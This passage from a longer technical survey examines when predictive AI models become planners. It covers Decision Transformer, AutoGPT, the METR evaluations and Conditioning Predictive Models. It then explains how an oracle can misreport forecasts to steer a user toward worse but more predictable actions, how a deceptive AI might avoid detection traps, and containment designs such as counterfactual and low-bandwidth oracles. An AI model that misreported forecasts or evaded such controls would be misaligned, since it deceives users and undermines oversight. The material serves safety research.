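After k rounds of conditioning on success, an action's probability is proportional to P(action) × P(success | action)ᵏ. The action most likely to succeed therefore becomes almost certain eventually, however rare it was at first, as long as its starting probability was above zero. Similarly, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, proved that for sequences of actions in a finite world, repeated conditioning on success converges on an optimal policy if the first policy gives every action some chance.

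This method has all four parts of a planner, although they aren't explicit in its code. P(success | action) combines a world model with a goal score, P(action) supplies the candidate actions, and conditioning on success selects among them. The method also supports the claim that evaluation and planning share a world model. An evaluator estimates P(success | action), and anyone who also knows how common each action is can turn those estimates into recommendations with one line of arithmetic.

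A user may not need to retrain the predictor. If each operator always took the same route, the user could ask which route an operator with three on-time deliveries in a row probably took. The predictor would give route B a probability of 96 percent, the same as after three rounds of retraining. Asking a language model for the work of a leading expert relies on the same effect.

### Asking for a score

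Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, built a system that plays games and controls simulated robots this way. They took recordings of other agents' behaviour and labelled each step with the total reward the agent went on to collect. They then trained a transformer to predict each recorded action from this total, the current situation and the steps before it. To use the model, a person asks for a high total:

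```
def play(wanted_score, state):
    history = []
    while not finished(state):
        action = predict_action(history, wanted_score, state)
        new_state, reward = carry_out(action)
        history.append((wanted_score, state, action))
        wanted_score = wanted_score - reward
        state = new_state
```

The loop handles one action per time step. If the user asks for 10 points and the first action earns 3, the program lowers the target for the remaining actions to 7.

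In a simple demonstration, the researchers trained the model on random walks through a network of points. The model produced shortest paths when they asked for the highest possible score at each point, even though the walks in its training data weren't aimed at finding them.

Decision Transformer was also tested on four Atari games, after being trained on 1 percent of the recorded play of a program that had learned each game. In the table, 0 is the score of random play and 100 is a professional player's score. Plain imitation uses the same network without a requested score, and CQL is a leading method that learns to rate actions.

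| Game | Plain imitation | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 139 | 268 | 211 |
| Pong | 85 | 106 | 112 |
| Qbert | 17 | 15 | 104 |
| Seaquest | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The Breakout score varied widely across three training runs. On nine tests with simulated walking robots, where an expert scores 100, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, CQL 63.9 and plain imitation 46.4. Asking for a high score can therefore produce much better results than plain imitation, though it made no improvement in Qbert.

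Much of Decision Transformer's gain probably comes from imitating the best part of the data. When Chen and colleagues trained an imitator on only the highest-scoring recordings, it did about as well as Decision Transformer in most of the robot environments. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the method's central limitation is difficulty with "trajectory stitching", which means joining the good beginning of one recording to the good ending of another. If every operator made a mistake somewhere, a planner with a world model could still find a route without mistakes, but a model that predicts what successful operators did may not.

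### Luck and skill

Conditioning on success goes wrong when success depends on chance. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show this in *You Can't Count on Luck* with a game that has three actions. The first always earns 1 point. The second is a gamble that earns 1 point half the time and loses 6 points otherwise. The third never earns exactly 1 point. The recorded players chose each action with equal probability.

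When the user asks for 1 point, the model imitates players who got 1 point. Two-thirds of them took the safe action and one-third won the gamble, so the model gambles a third of the time. This group excludes the players who gambled and lost. The gamble's average result is −2.5, so the model's average score is ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17. More data would not help, because the model already correctly predicts what the players who got 1 point did.

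The effect was easy to miss because the usual tests, including Atari, involve little chance. Paster and colleagues made three tests that involve more, on which the best possible average score is 1:

| Test | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

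ESPER, their fix, sorts the recordings into groups that reflect what the player did but not how lucky the player was, and labels each recording with its group's average score. In the gambling game, every recording of a gamble is labeled −2.5, so a request for 1 point leads only to the safe action. To sort the recordings, ESPER has to train a model of how chance affects the environment, which brings back some of the world modeling that Decision Transformer avoided.

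Repeated retraining also helps in this game. If the model learns from its own 1-point games, it gambles a fifth of the time after the first round and a ninth of the time after the second. But if the user asks for a score that only a gamble can reach, the model will gamble every time, even after retraining.

### Predicting a weaker player's next moves

Douglas and colleagues found another error, which occurs even without luck. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next. A player who starts with a diamond and later chooses a heart always loses.

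Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they usually play a heart later. As a result, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, and a model that predicts a winner's moves will start with a heart equally often. When it starts with a diamond, it always plays two more, because every winner who started that way did. It plays the best opening only a third of the time because the players in its data usually failed to follow it with two more diamonds.

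Retraining corrects this too, raising the chance of starting with a diamond from one-third to one-half, then two-thirds. The researchers also trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and had it play first against a random opponent. It scored 0.57 on average, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. When they asked for a win, it scored 0.71, and after two rounds of training on its own games it scored 0.83.

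Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers could leave such errors in place to limit what a system can do. This is one of the few proposals for keeping even an accurate predictor from becoming a good planner. But the protection lasts only until someone retrains the model on its own successful attempts.

### AutoGPT

In 2023, programmers began wrapping similar requests for success around language models. The best-known program, AutoGPT, gave GPT-4 a goal and a list of tools and asked what a capable assistant would do next. It carried out the answer, added the result to the prompt and asked again:

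```
def run(goal):
    history = []
    while True:
        action = ask("What would a capable assistant do next?", goal, history)
        if action == "finish":
            return history
        history.append((action, carry_out(action)))
```

Unlike WebDreamer, this program doesn't simulate outcomes or compare actions. "Capable assistant" has the role of Decision Transformer's requested score.

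AutoGPT did not work very well. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, noted its limited ability to deal with the real world. They tested agents of this type on a simulated shop and on household tasks described in text, and the agents did significantly better with suggestions from a model trained to imitate successful behaviour on such tasks. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that AutoGPT did noticeably worse than METR's own simplest agent loop running the same model.

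### The same loop before and after training

METR's tests also help separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of training. The researchers ran two versions of GPT-4 in the same simple loop on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, building a small website and answering research questions. One version had only been trained to predict text. The other was the June 2023 release, which had also gone through OpenAI's post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant and includes reinforcement learning from human ratings.

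| Model | Scaffold | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training | simple loop | 5% (± 2) |
| GPT-4 after post-training | simple loop | 30% (± 6) |
| GPT-4 after post-training | more tools, best of eight proposed actions at each step | 38% (± 6) |

Post-training added 25 points, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. The most elaborate scaffold searched over actions and chose among them using a model trained on 8,947 human ratings, but it added only 8 points, which could be chance.

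The 5 percent figure may be too low. The researchers gave the text predictor an example of an agent at work, but they spent only a day or two improving its prompt. The comparison also covers post-training as a whole, so it does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Two later studies do isolate it, although neither is known to have started from a plain text predictor. In *AgentSpec* (2026), a study of agents in simulated environments, an agent with the basic scaffold scored −3.07 before reinforcement learning and 5.80 after. Adding memory tools to the trained model did not reliably help, but they worked better with a model that had practised summarizing its own history during training. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-3B with the much larger GPT-4o, which was run in several scaffolds. After reinforcement learning on the tasks,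 the smaller model beat GPT-4o on 9 of 12.

For models that already have this training, the evidence about scaffolds is mixed. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the specialized scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell with METR's own, one of which is just a loop of acting and observing. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did not complete longer tasks with the specialized scaffolds. But Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on a public leaderboard and found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than the choice of model did. In the most extreme cases, switching scaffolds cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy about a hundredfold. The same scaffold could help one model and hurt another, and some scaffolds may have been too closely fitted to their tests.

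A good scaffold can therefore make a trained agent cheaper and sometimes better, but most of the ability to act in METR's comparison came from training. A loop around GPT-4's text predictor produced a poor agent, which gives some support to the claim that a predictor can be kept from becoming a planner. The support is limited because LLaMA-33B, also a plain text predictor, solved most four-move block puzzles when researchers put it in a search loop. Reinforcement learning also resembles the retraining in the route example, since the model acts and training makes the successful actions more likely. Anyone with a copy of a predictor and a way to recognize success can start that process.

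### Choosing what to predict

Some safety researchers have proposed keeping the model as a predictor and getting useful work from it by carefully choosing what to ask it to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a system that predicts what a "camera" would show. The camera is the process that collects text for training. A prompt is an observation from that camera, and the model predicts what would probably appear next to it.

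They hope to use this to get research from the model, such as AI safety research, by having it predict what capable people would write. In one test, they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there is no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, a respected research group, the model wrote that the report contained a full solution. This attempt was more serious, or at least more confident. A prompt can specify only what a document looks like, so it can't ensure that a text claiming to solve the problem actually does.

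The main danger also follows from Bayes' rule, applied to authors instead of actions. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game was almost certainly played by people, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, a predictor prompted for better research than people are likely to produce may assign a high probability to an AI having written it. If it also assigns a high probability to powerful AIs being dangerous, it will predict what a dangerous AI would write, which may include text meant to manipulate the reader.

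Suppose the predictor estimates that people write 99.9 percent of papers on a subject and a dangerous AI writes 0.1 percent. Half of the AI's papers would fit any of these descriptions:

| The user asks for | Share of human papers that fit | Chance that the AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| a competent paper | 1 in 2 | 0.1% |
| an outstanding paper | 1 in 1,000 | 33% |
| an apparent solution to a famous problem | 1 in a million | 99.8% |

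The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent for this to matter. Hubinger and colleagues compare a weaker predictor to a person who tries to do exactly what a malicious superintelligence would do, and say nobody should follow that person's advice. The training data doesn't need to contain a malicious superintelligence either, as long as the model can infer that one might exist.

One of many possible remedies is to describe, in the prompt, a world where advanced AI is unlikely, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. But the predictor may assign a higher probability to a secret, powerful AI having faked the news than to the disaster itself. The prompt would then make the problem worse. Training only on old text partly avoids this but gives up useful data. Removing all AI-written text from the training data is difficult, and an AI could still influence what people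 write.

Dividing the research into many short projects keeps each request plausible, but the user cannot use the results of one project in the next. A year's worth of research is even less likely to be human work if it appears overnight than if it appears after a year.

Another remedy is to ask for less. The user tries increasingly ambitious prompts and stops when the answers no longer improve, since going further adds risk without any benefit. Hubinger and colleagues think careful prompts might safely produce work as good as any group of people could do, but nothing better. This protects people only if every user shows restraint, and trying a more ambitious prompt takes almost no effort.

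### Later replies

Hubinger's follow-up, *Agents vs predictors concrete differentiating factors*, argues that a deceptive agent and a model that only predicts what one would do respond differently to evidence. This answers the objection that the distinction makes no difference because their outputs are the same. If a prompt contains many examples of the model behaving badly, a predictor should infer that it is predicting a bad character and continue the bad behavior, while an agent whose goal is to behave well should ignore the examples.

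The follow-up also considers a trap that 1 percent of deceptive AIs would fall for. A deceptive agent would probably be one of the 99 percent that avoid it. A predictor imitates the whole range of deceptive AIs, so about 1 percent of its answers should reveal the deception, and testers can find those answers by taking many samples. The follow-up concludes that a predictor of deceptive AIs is dangerous but easier to detect and correct than a deceptive agent.

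Evidence since then supports the idea that training on prediction alone produces a predictor. Hubinger writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a late 2025 essay, that this has held as models have grown much larger. He lowered his estimate of the chance that such training alone leads to catastrophe from 5–10 percent to 1–5 percent.

Post-trained models may still work partly by predicting a character. Qureshi reports that the researcher Owain Evans guesses that most sophisticated agency in current models operates through such characters, or personas. Evans adds that cheating to get a higher reward may not fit this account. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a sceptical essay, grants that the theory explains some odd results, such as a model trained on archaic bird names that began to answer other questions in Victorian prose, as if the names were evidence about who was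 writing. Training data can therefore change which character a model predicts, even if nobody chose the data to do so.

The earlier warning about asking for excellent work also applies to reinforcement learning, which Hubinger argues selects for characters that succeed. A weak model imitates a superintelligent AI poorly, so training favors other characters. As models improve, the imitation becomes more successful, and training may begin to favor it. The imitated superintelligence might be well-intentioned, or it might be malicious and good at hiding its intentions. A developer could therefore get the dangerous prediction just by rewarding good results, even if nobody writes a reckless prompt. One response is the Scientist AI proposal to build a predictor that does not imitate authors at all.

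Hubinger worries most about reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. Such tasks favor gaining resources and power, as in Wentworth's argument about plans. Enough training on them could replace the predicted characters with an agent that has lasting goals of its own. Hubinger wrote in 2025 that developers had done little of this training but were clearly moving towards it. Careful prompting works by changing what a model predicts, so it would offer much less protection against such an agent.

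## Forecasts that choose the action: how an oracle can gain from misreporting

Careful prompting relies on the answers being the predictor's best estimates. That can fail once a scaffold acts on the answers. Suppose a program asks an oracle how likely each action is to succeed, takes the one with the highest forecast, and grades the oracle on the result:

```
forecasts = {action: oracle(action) for action in actions}
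chosen = max(actions, key=forecasts.get)
success = carry_out(chosen)        # 1 or 0
loss = (forecasts[chosen] - success) ** 2
```

The last line, squared error, is a proper scoring rule. This is a way of grading probability forecasts under which a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome does best by reporting honestly. If the true chance of success is p and the forecast is f, the expected loss is

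(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

An honest forecast makes the first part zero. The second part measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest when p is 50 percent and zero when the result is certain. A weather forecaster cannot change the second part, but this oracle can, because its forecasts determine which action the program takes.

Suppose action A succeeds 60 percent of the time and action B succeeds 5 percent of the time.

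| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | Chance of success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | A | 60% | 0.24 |
| 1% | 5% | B | 5% | 0.0475 |

Reporting A at 1 percent cuts the oracle's expected loss by four-fifths but lowers the user's chance of success from 60 to 5 percent. The oracle's forecasts would still look accurate in the records, because the program always takes B, which succeeds 5 percent of the time, as forecast, and nobody ever tests the forecast for A.

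Misreporting improves the oracle's score here because the worse action has the more predictable outcome. If A succeeded 97 percent of the time, an honest oracle would expect a loss of only 0.029 and would have no reason to steer the program towards B. This scoring therefore favors actions with nearly certain results, whether good or bad. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who can announce a terrible jam on a highway where traffic is hard to predict, so that drivers take another route where it is easier to predict.

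An oracle "gains" only in the sense that some answers score better than others. Whether training would produce an oracle that gives those answers is a separate and disputed question.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that changing the scoring rule is not enough to remove the incentive to misreport. Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that their result covers a single forecaster, a user who always takes the action with the best forecast, and any rule that treats all outcomes alike. Later proposals each drop one of these conditions.

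### Testing every action

One option is to take the other actions occasionally. This idea comes from research on decision markets, in which traders forecast the results of several actions and a decision maker acts on the final forecasts. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed these markets in 1999, suggested cancelling the bets on actions the decision maker did not take.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader could exploit this. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever the market rates more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a 67 percent chance and wind 40 percent. A trader thinks solar's chance is only 33 percent but agrees with the figure for wind. The market pays traders for improving its forecast for the option the company chooses. If the trader corrects only the solar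 forecast, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. But if the trader also reports wind at 0 percent, the company chooses solar and the trader gets paid for the correction.

Their solution is to give every action some chance of being chosen and to divide the score by the chance the chosen action had. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If every question might be graded, and the less likely ones count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

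Suppose the program takes the action with the higher forecast 90 percent of the time and the other action 10 percent of the time. An honest oracle's expected loss is

0.9 × (0.24 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.0475 / 0.1) = 0.2875

The chances cancel out, so the oracle can't improve its score by changing which action is more likely. If it reports A at 1 percent, its expected loss rises to 0.636, because the program sometimes takes A and the forecast turns out to be wrong.

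This method guarantees that honesty about every action gets the best score. Chen and colleagues also prove that a decision market can't provide this guarantee unless every action has some chance of being taken. The program must therefore sometimes take B, which is unacceptable if B could kill someone. If the program takes an action only once in 10,000 decisions, the loss for that action counts 10,000 times as much, and Hudson points out that training an AI this way would take an enormous amount of data. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, did train simulated agents with rules of this kind, on a problem where each choice reveals only its own result.

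### Paying by results

Another option is to give the oracle a stake in the outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study an expert who recommends an action and predicts how well it will turn out. They prove that the scoring rules that make honesty the expert's best strategy all amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the user's project.

Suppose a share pays 1 point if the action succeeds and nothing if it fails. The user sells it in small pieces at a price that rises steadily from 0 to 1 point per share, so a fraction q of the share costs q²/2 points. If the program takes A, the expert does best by buying 60 percent of the share, for an expected profit of 0.18 points. If the program takes B, the expert does best by buying 5 percent, for an expected profit of about 0.001 points. The expert therefore recommends A, and the fraction it buys reveals A's chance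 of success.

In general, these rules can reward honesty about the best action and its expected value, but not about other details, such as how risky it is. Rewarding accuracy about those details would give the expert a reason to recommend a predictable action. Boeken and colleagues found an exception for users who know that the expected values of any two actions differ by at least a certain amount. These users can add an accuracy bonus smaller than that amount without changing which action the expert prefers.

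Rewarding an oracle by results requires the user to put a value on every outcome, which is often difficult. Hudson adds that this method can fail if the outcome changes what the user values or reports. It also defeats much of the purpose of an oracle, because an oracle with shares in a project scores best when the project succeeds and so has the same goal score as a planner.

### Cancelling the reward for predictability

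The remaining proposals keep the oracle's score tied to accuracy but remove the advantage of predictable actions. Boeken and colleagues suggest estimating the unpredictable part of the loss, p(1 − p), and subtracting it. This is possible when one forecast applies to several similar cases. If the program takes the chosen action n times and a fraction p̂ of the attempts succeed, the loss becomes

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

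The second term corrects for luck in a small number of attempts. The whole expression equals (f − p)² on average, so an honest oracle's expected loss is zero whether the program takes A or B. The method needs at least two attempts at the action. It also gives the oracle no reason to be accurate about actions the program doesn't take, so a careless forecast for A could still lead the user to B.

Hudson's proposal uses two or more oracles and scores each by how much smaller its loss is than the average loss of the others. If the program takes a more predictable action, every oracle's loss falls by the same amount and the scores don't change. For each action, the program uses the most favorable forecast it receives. With two oracles and the same two actions, there are three ways to misreport:

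- If one oracle reports A at 1 percent and the other at 60, the program still takes A. The first oracle's expected loss is 0.588 and the second's is 0.24, so the first scores −0.348.
- If both report A at 1 percent, the program takes B and both score 0. But either could then report 60 percent, get the program to take A, and score 0.348.
- If one reports B at 90 percent, the program takes B, and that oracle scores about −0.72.

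Hudson proves that whenever no oracle could do better by changing its own report, the program takes the user's preferred action and all forecasts for that action are honest. The user never has to assign a number to each outcome or take a bad action. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition gives the guarantee, so a developer is unlikely to get that guarantee by accident.

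The main assumption is that all the oracles know the true probabilities. If they make different mistakes, a program that uses the most favorable forecast will tend to pick the action with the most optimistic mistake, much as a long search does with a faulty world model. The user must also describe the actions in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks about restaurants but not about dishes. An oracle could then predict a disappointing lunch, which would lead the professor to order something cheap and make the prediction come true. A detailed list may be very long, but the program can repeatedly divide it in half and ask which half contains the best action. With a million actions, this takes about 20 comparisons.

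Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training took into account how each forecast would affect the user's choice. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about the actions the user took, but their accuracy about actions in general rose at first and then fell, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, the forecasts and the user's results both kept improving. Competition also removed steering that a network had already learned. It did this better than just removing the reward for steering, and it worked best when the network competed against a slightly different version of itself. The experiment shows that steering can appear when training rewards it, although the world was tiny and the reward unusually direct.

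### Forecasts that make themselves come true

A forecast can also affect the outcome when no program acts on it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

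p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

At 10, 60 and 90 percent, the last part is zero, so each of these forecasts would be exactly right once announced. They are self-fulfilling predictions, forecasts that come true because people hear them and act on them. The formula for expected loss gives a score for these and other forecasts:

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected loss |
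|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

An AI could accurately forecast either a safe bank or a probable bank run, with the same loss, so requiring it to be honest doesn't determine which forecast it announces. But an AI that optimized its score would announce that a run was certain. That forecast gets the best score even though it is inaccurate, since announcing it makes a run 95 percent likely.

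Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it is at an extreme such as 0 or 100 percent. If raising a forecast by 10 points raises the true chance by 2 points, the best-scoring forecast under squared error is too extreme by a fifth of its distance from 50 percent. When that forecast is 90 percent, for example, the true chance is 82 percent. In simulations with up to five possible outcomes, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common. A special scoring rule can make the error as small as the user likes for yes-or-no questions, but no proper scoring rule can do so for questions with three or more outcomes. Even for yes-or-no questions, the penalty for a given mistake then varies enormously across probabilities.

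Sometimes no forecast would be accurate. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, if the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above one half, a government introduces social distancing, which keeps cases low. Otherwise it does nothing and cases are high. A forecaster can still be accurate by predicting many cases without distancing and few with it. But the government will use these conditional forecasts to choose a policy, which brings back the problem of actions A and B.

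A prediction can influence people even if the AI that makes it isn't trying to. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people repeatedly decided whether to take one box or two while an AI predicted their choice. The AI always made the same prediction for a given person, but its accuracy still rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, mostly because people who were always told they would take two boxes did so more often. This may partly be ordinary learning, because in Newcomb's problem, the puzzle these choices come from, taking both boxes pays more if the prediction never changes.

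### Grading only unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose two designs for an oracle that might be far more intelligent than its users and would get its highest reward by escaping their control. The first is the counterfactual oracle:

1. The oracle gives its answer.
2. Usually, the program switches the oracle off with a score of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
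3. Occasionally, at random, the program hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome and grades the oracle with a proper scoring rule.

The oracle's score depends only on cases where nobody reads its answer, so it can't gain by influencing a reader. It scores best by honestly forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Each company earned a fixed profit if nobody saw the prediction, and 70 percent of that profit plus 60 percent of the prediction if people did. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after people read a prediction of 6. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have been correct after people read it. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for read ones.

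The design works only for questions whose answers an automatic system can check without being manipulated. Checking whether a medical treatment works, for example, requires someone to give the treatment even when the forecast goes unread. With actions A and B, the program would have to choose between them without the forecasts in those cases, perhaps by tossing a coin, so it would sometimes take B, as it does when it tests every action. The design also requires that people not ask a second oracle the same question after the first oracle's answer is hidden. Otherwise, the first oracle's best forecast would take into account how people respond to the second.

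### A short list of answers

The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only pick from a list of answers that its makers consider safe. For example, it could be asked which of several stocks will do best over the next week. It scores 1 for picking the best stock and 0 for the worst, with equal steps in between. Because it can output only the name of a stock, it has little room for a manipulative message.

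People read these answers, so naming a stock may still raise its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it. A short list of allowed answers limits what the oracle can say, but it doesn't remove the incentive to pick an answer that makes itself true, because even one word is enough to send a user to action B.

The oracle's score must also depend only on the present question. Otherwise, the oracle could give a series of individually safe answers that are dangerous together. The same problem arises if two oracles each supply half of a longer answer. If each chooses from 32 safe messages, there are 1,024 combinations, which the makers may not have checked for safety.

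This design can handle some questions that have no checkable answer. If the oracle recommends a research project, the user can fund it along with another project picked at random, then score the oracle on how much better its choice turned out. This makes the oracle more useful, but its score then depends on events that its answer helps to cause.

### Reporting a range by a fixed rule

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual oracle describes the wrong world. Suppose the founder of a startup asks how likely it is to succeed. The founder and the investors will read the answer, which will affect how hard they work and how much they invest, so a forecast that assumes nobody reads it doesn't describe their situation. This is a good objection where people react strongly to the forecast, as with the invented companies, but it matters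 less for a question such as the chance of an earthquake, which doesn't depend on what people believe.

In Heitzig's example, announcing that a founder has a 10 percent chance of success makes the chance 10 percent, and announcing 90 percent makes it 90 percent. Announcing 80 percent also makes itself true, but it is unstable because a slightly different forecast would lead away from it. An oracle that picks one of these numbers makes a decision about the founder's future that nobody asked it to make. Heitzig accepts that the answer will influence people but wants to take this choice away from the oracle.

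The oracle would report a set of probabilities C that satisfies

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Here C′ is any subset of the reported set, and f(C′) is the chance of success if people act on C′. The equation means that the reported set contains every chance of success that could result from acting on one of its subsets, and nothing else. Several sets may satisfy the equation, but the Knaster–Tarski theorem ensures that one of them is contained in all the others, and the oracle reports that one.

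The calculation is simplest if the answer must be a range and people's reactions are fairly regular. It starts with the chance of success if the oracle says nothing, which is 40 percent in the example. Heitzig's formula for the founder's reaction gives a 31 percent chance if the oracle announces 40 percent, 23 if it announces 31, and 17 if it announces 23. These numbers approach 10, so the oracle reports "10 to 40 percent." If the starting point were 85 percent, it would report "85 to 90 percent." If forecasts had no effect on the outcome, the range would be a single number.

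A fixed rule can still lead to a bad result. A founder who hears "10 to 40 percent" may give up, although a forecast of 90 percent would also have come true. Heitzig argues for leaving out 90 percent, because a person who started at 40 and kept asking for an updated forecast would never get there. A second version of the rule includes every self-fulfilling value and gives "10 to 90 percent." This range treats those values equally, but the founder learns very little from it. Heitzig leaves open which version is better.

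The rule also requires knowing f, so the system must predict how people would react to answers they will never hear. Only the prediction for the announced answer can be checked against what happens, so the others could be wrong without anyone noticing, like the forecast for action A. Heitzig proposes that a neural network predict these reactions and ordinary code calculate the set. The network would receive no training signal from the code's choice. The proposal is meant to fit into Scientist AI, a design whose training does not depend on the effects of its deployed answers.

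### Whether training for accuracy leads to steering

The oracle described so far gives whatever answer scores best. Developers don't train most predictors to do that. They usually fit a model to records of past events, and the model's predictions can't change how those events turned out.

Suppose people took action B 1,000 times and succeeded 50 times. Training moves the forecast for B towards 5 percent. It doesn't account for how the loss would have changed if a lower forecast for A had led people to take B, so it doesn't push the forecast for A down. Without data on A, it also can't correct that forecast if it is wrong. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated training of this kind, with outcomes held fixed at each step, leads to accurate forecasts under suitable conditions. In the bank example, a model that starts at 50 percent drifts down to 10, and one that starts at 70 drifts up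 to 90. The forecast could still contribute to a bank run, but the training doesn't select it for that effect.

By contrast, if the model is trained by reinforcement learning on the results of deployed forecasts and ever happens to report A at 1 percent, its loss falls and training reinforces the misreport.

Hudson lists several ways steering could arise without this kind of training. One is selection among models. If a company tries ten forecasters and keeps the one with the best record, a model that underrates A by mistake will beat accurate models, because its expected loss is 0.0475 and theirs is 0.24. Another is search, where a model looks through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. A model trained only on historical data might also begin to steer after deployment, when its forecasts can affect what happens.

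That last possibility is the main counter-argument to the claim that ordinary training is safe. It builds on Yudkowsky's point that an AI has to decide how to think. Training reinforces the decisions that improve accuracy, so the best predictor may be a system that reasons about consequences and takes whatever option makes its predictions most accurate. When it is predicting outcomes from old records, it can't change them, so it looks like any other good predictor. Once people act on its answers, it can also make its predictions more accurate by influencing what those people do.

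One reply is that success on old records is equally consistent with a model that outputs error messages after deployment, so it doesn't explain why training would produce steering in particular. A second reply is that gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a model in small steps. An early version that tried to steer would sometimes do so during training, where steering could only make its forecasts worse, and training would weaken the tendency. This second reply is less convincing for a model that learns to predict the world very well before it has any opportunity to steer, because training would never have penalized the attempt.

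Neither experiment shows a model that trained only on fixed records and then began to manipulate its users, so they don't settle whether this can happen. Hudson's networks learned to steer the user because their training included the effect of their forecasts on the user. Leela's network learned to look ahead from prediction training, but it looked ahead in the game it was predicting, not at the effects of its own output on people.

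The case for safety is therefore fairly strong for a model that developers train once on old data, and weaker for one they keep updating. A company that sells forecasts will want to reward the model when its forecasts turn out to be accurate. Doing so restores the incentive to misreport, even if the company never changes the scaffold.

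## Scientist AI: a predictor designed to have no goals

LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation in Montreal, is designing Scientist AI, an AI whose training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. LawZero's scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the design, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) added a mathematical argument for its safety.

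Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that an AI could escape human control only if it had intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. They want Scientist AI to have a great deal of intelligence, very little ability to act, and no goals. The design responds to what they call implicit agency, which means goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified. Language models could acquire it by learning to imitate people, who have goals, and then through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for pleasing the people who rate their answers.

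The central component of Scientist AI is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. A scaffold of ordinary code then releases or withholds each answer.

### Facts and records of what people said

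A language model learns which words usually come next, so its answers resemble what a person might write. LawZero would first change the training text, a step it calls contextualization. It would enter direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems as facts, and everything else as a claim somebody made, with the source and date. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat would become a true statement that its author made this claim. Whether the Earth is flat would become a latent variable, which the Predictor has to infer because the data do not contain the answer.

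Suppose the delivery robot's operators receive ten messages saying that the kitchen is closed, all copied from the same memo. Before the memo, the chance of this was 50 percent, and memos like this are right 80 percent of the time. The memo raises the chance to 80 percent, and the copies should add nothing. A system that counted each message as separate evidence would multiply the odds by 4 ten times and reach more than 99.9999 percent. With records of who wrote what and when, the Predictor can learn that the one memo explains all ten messages.

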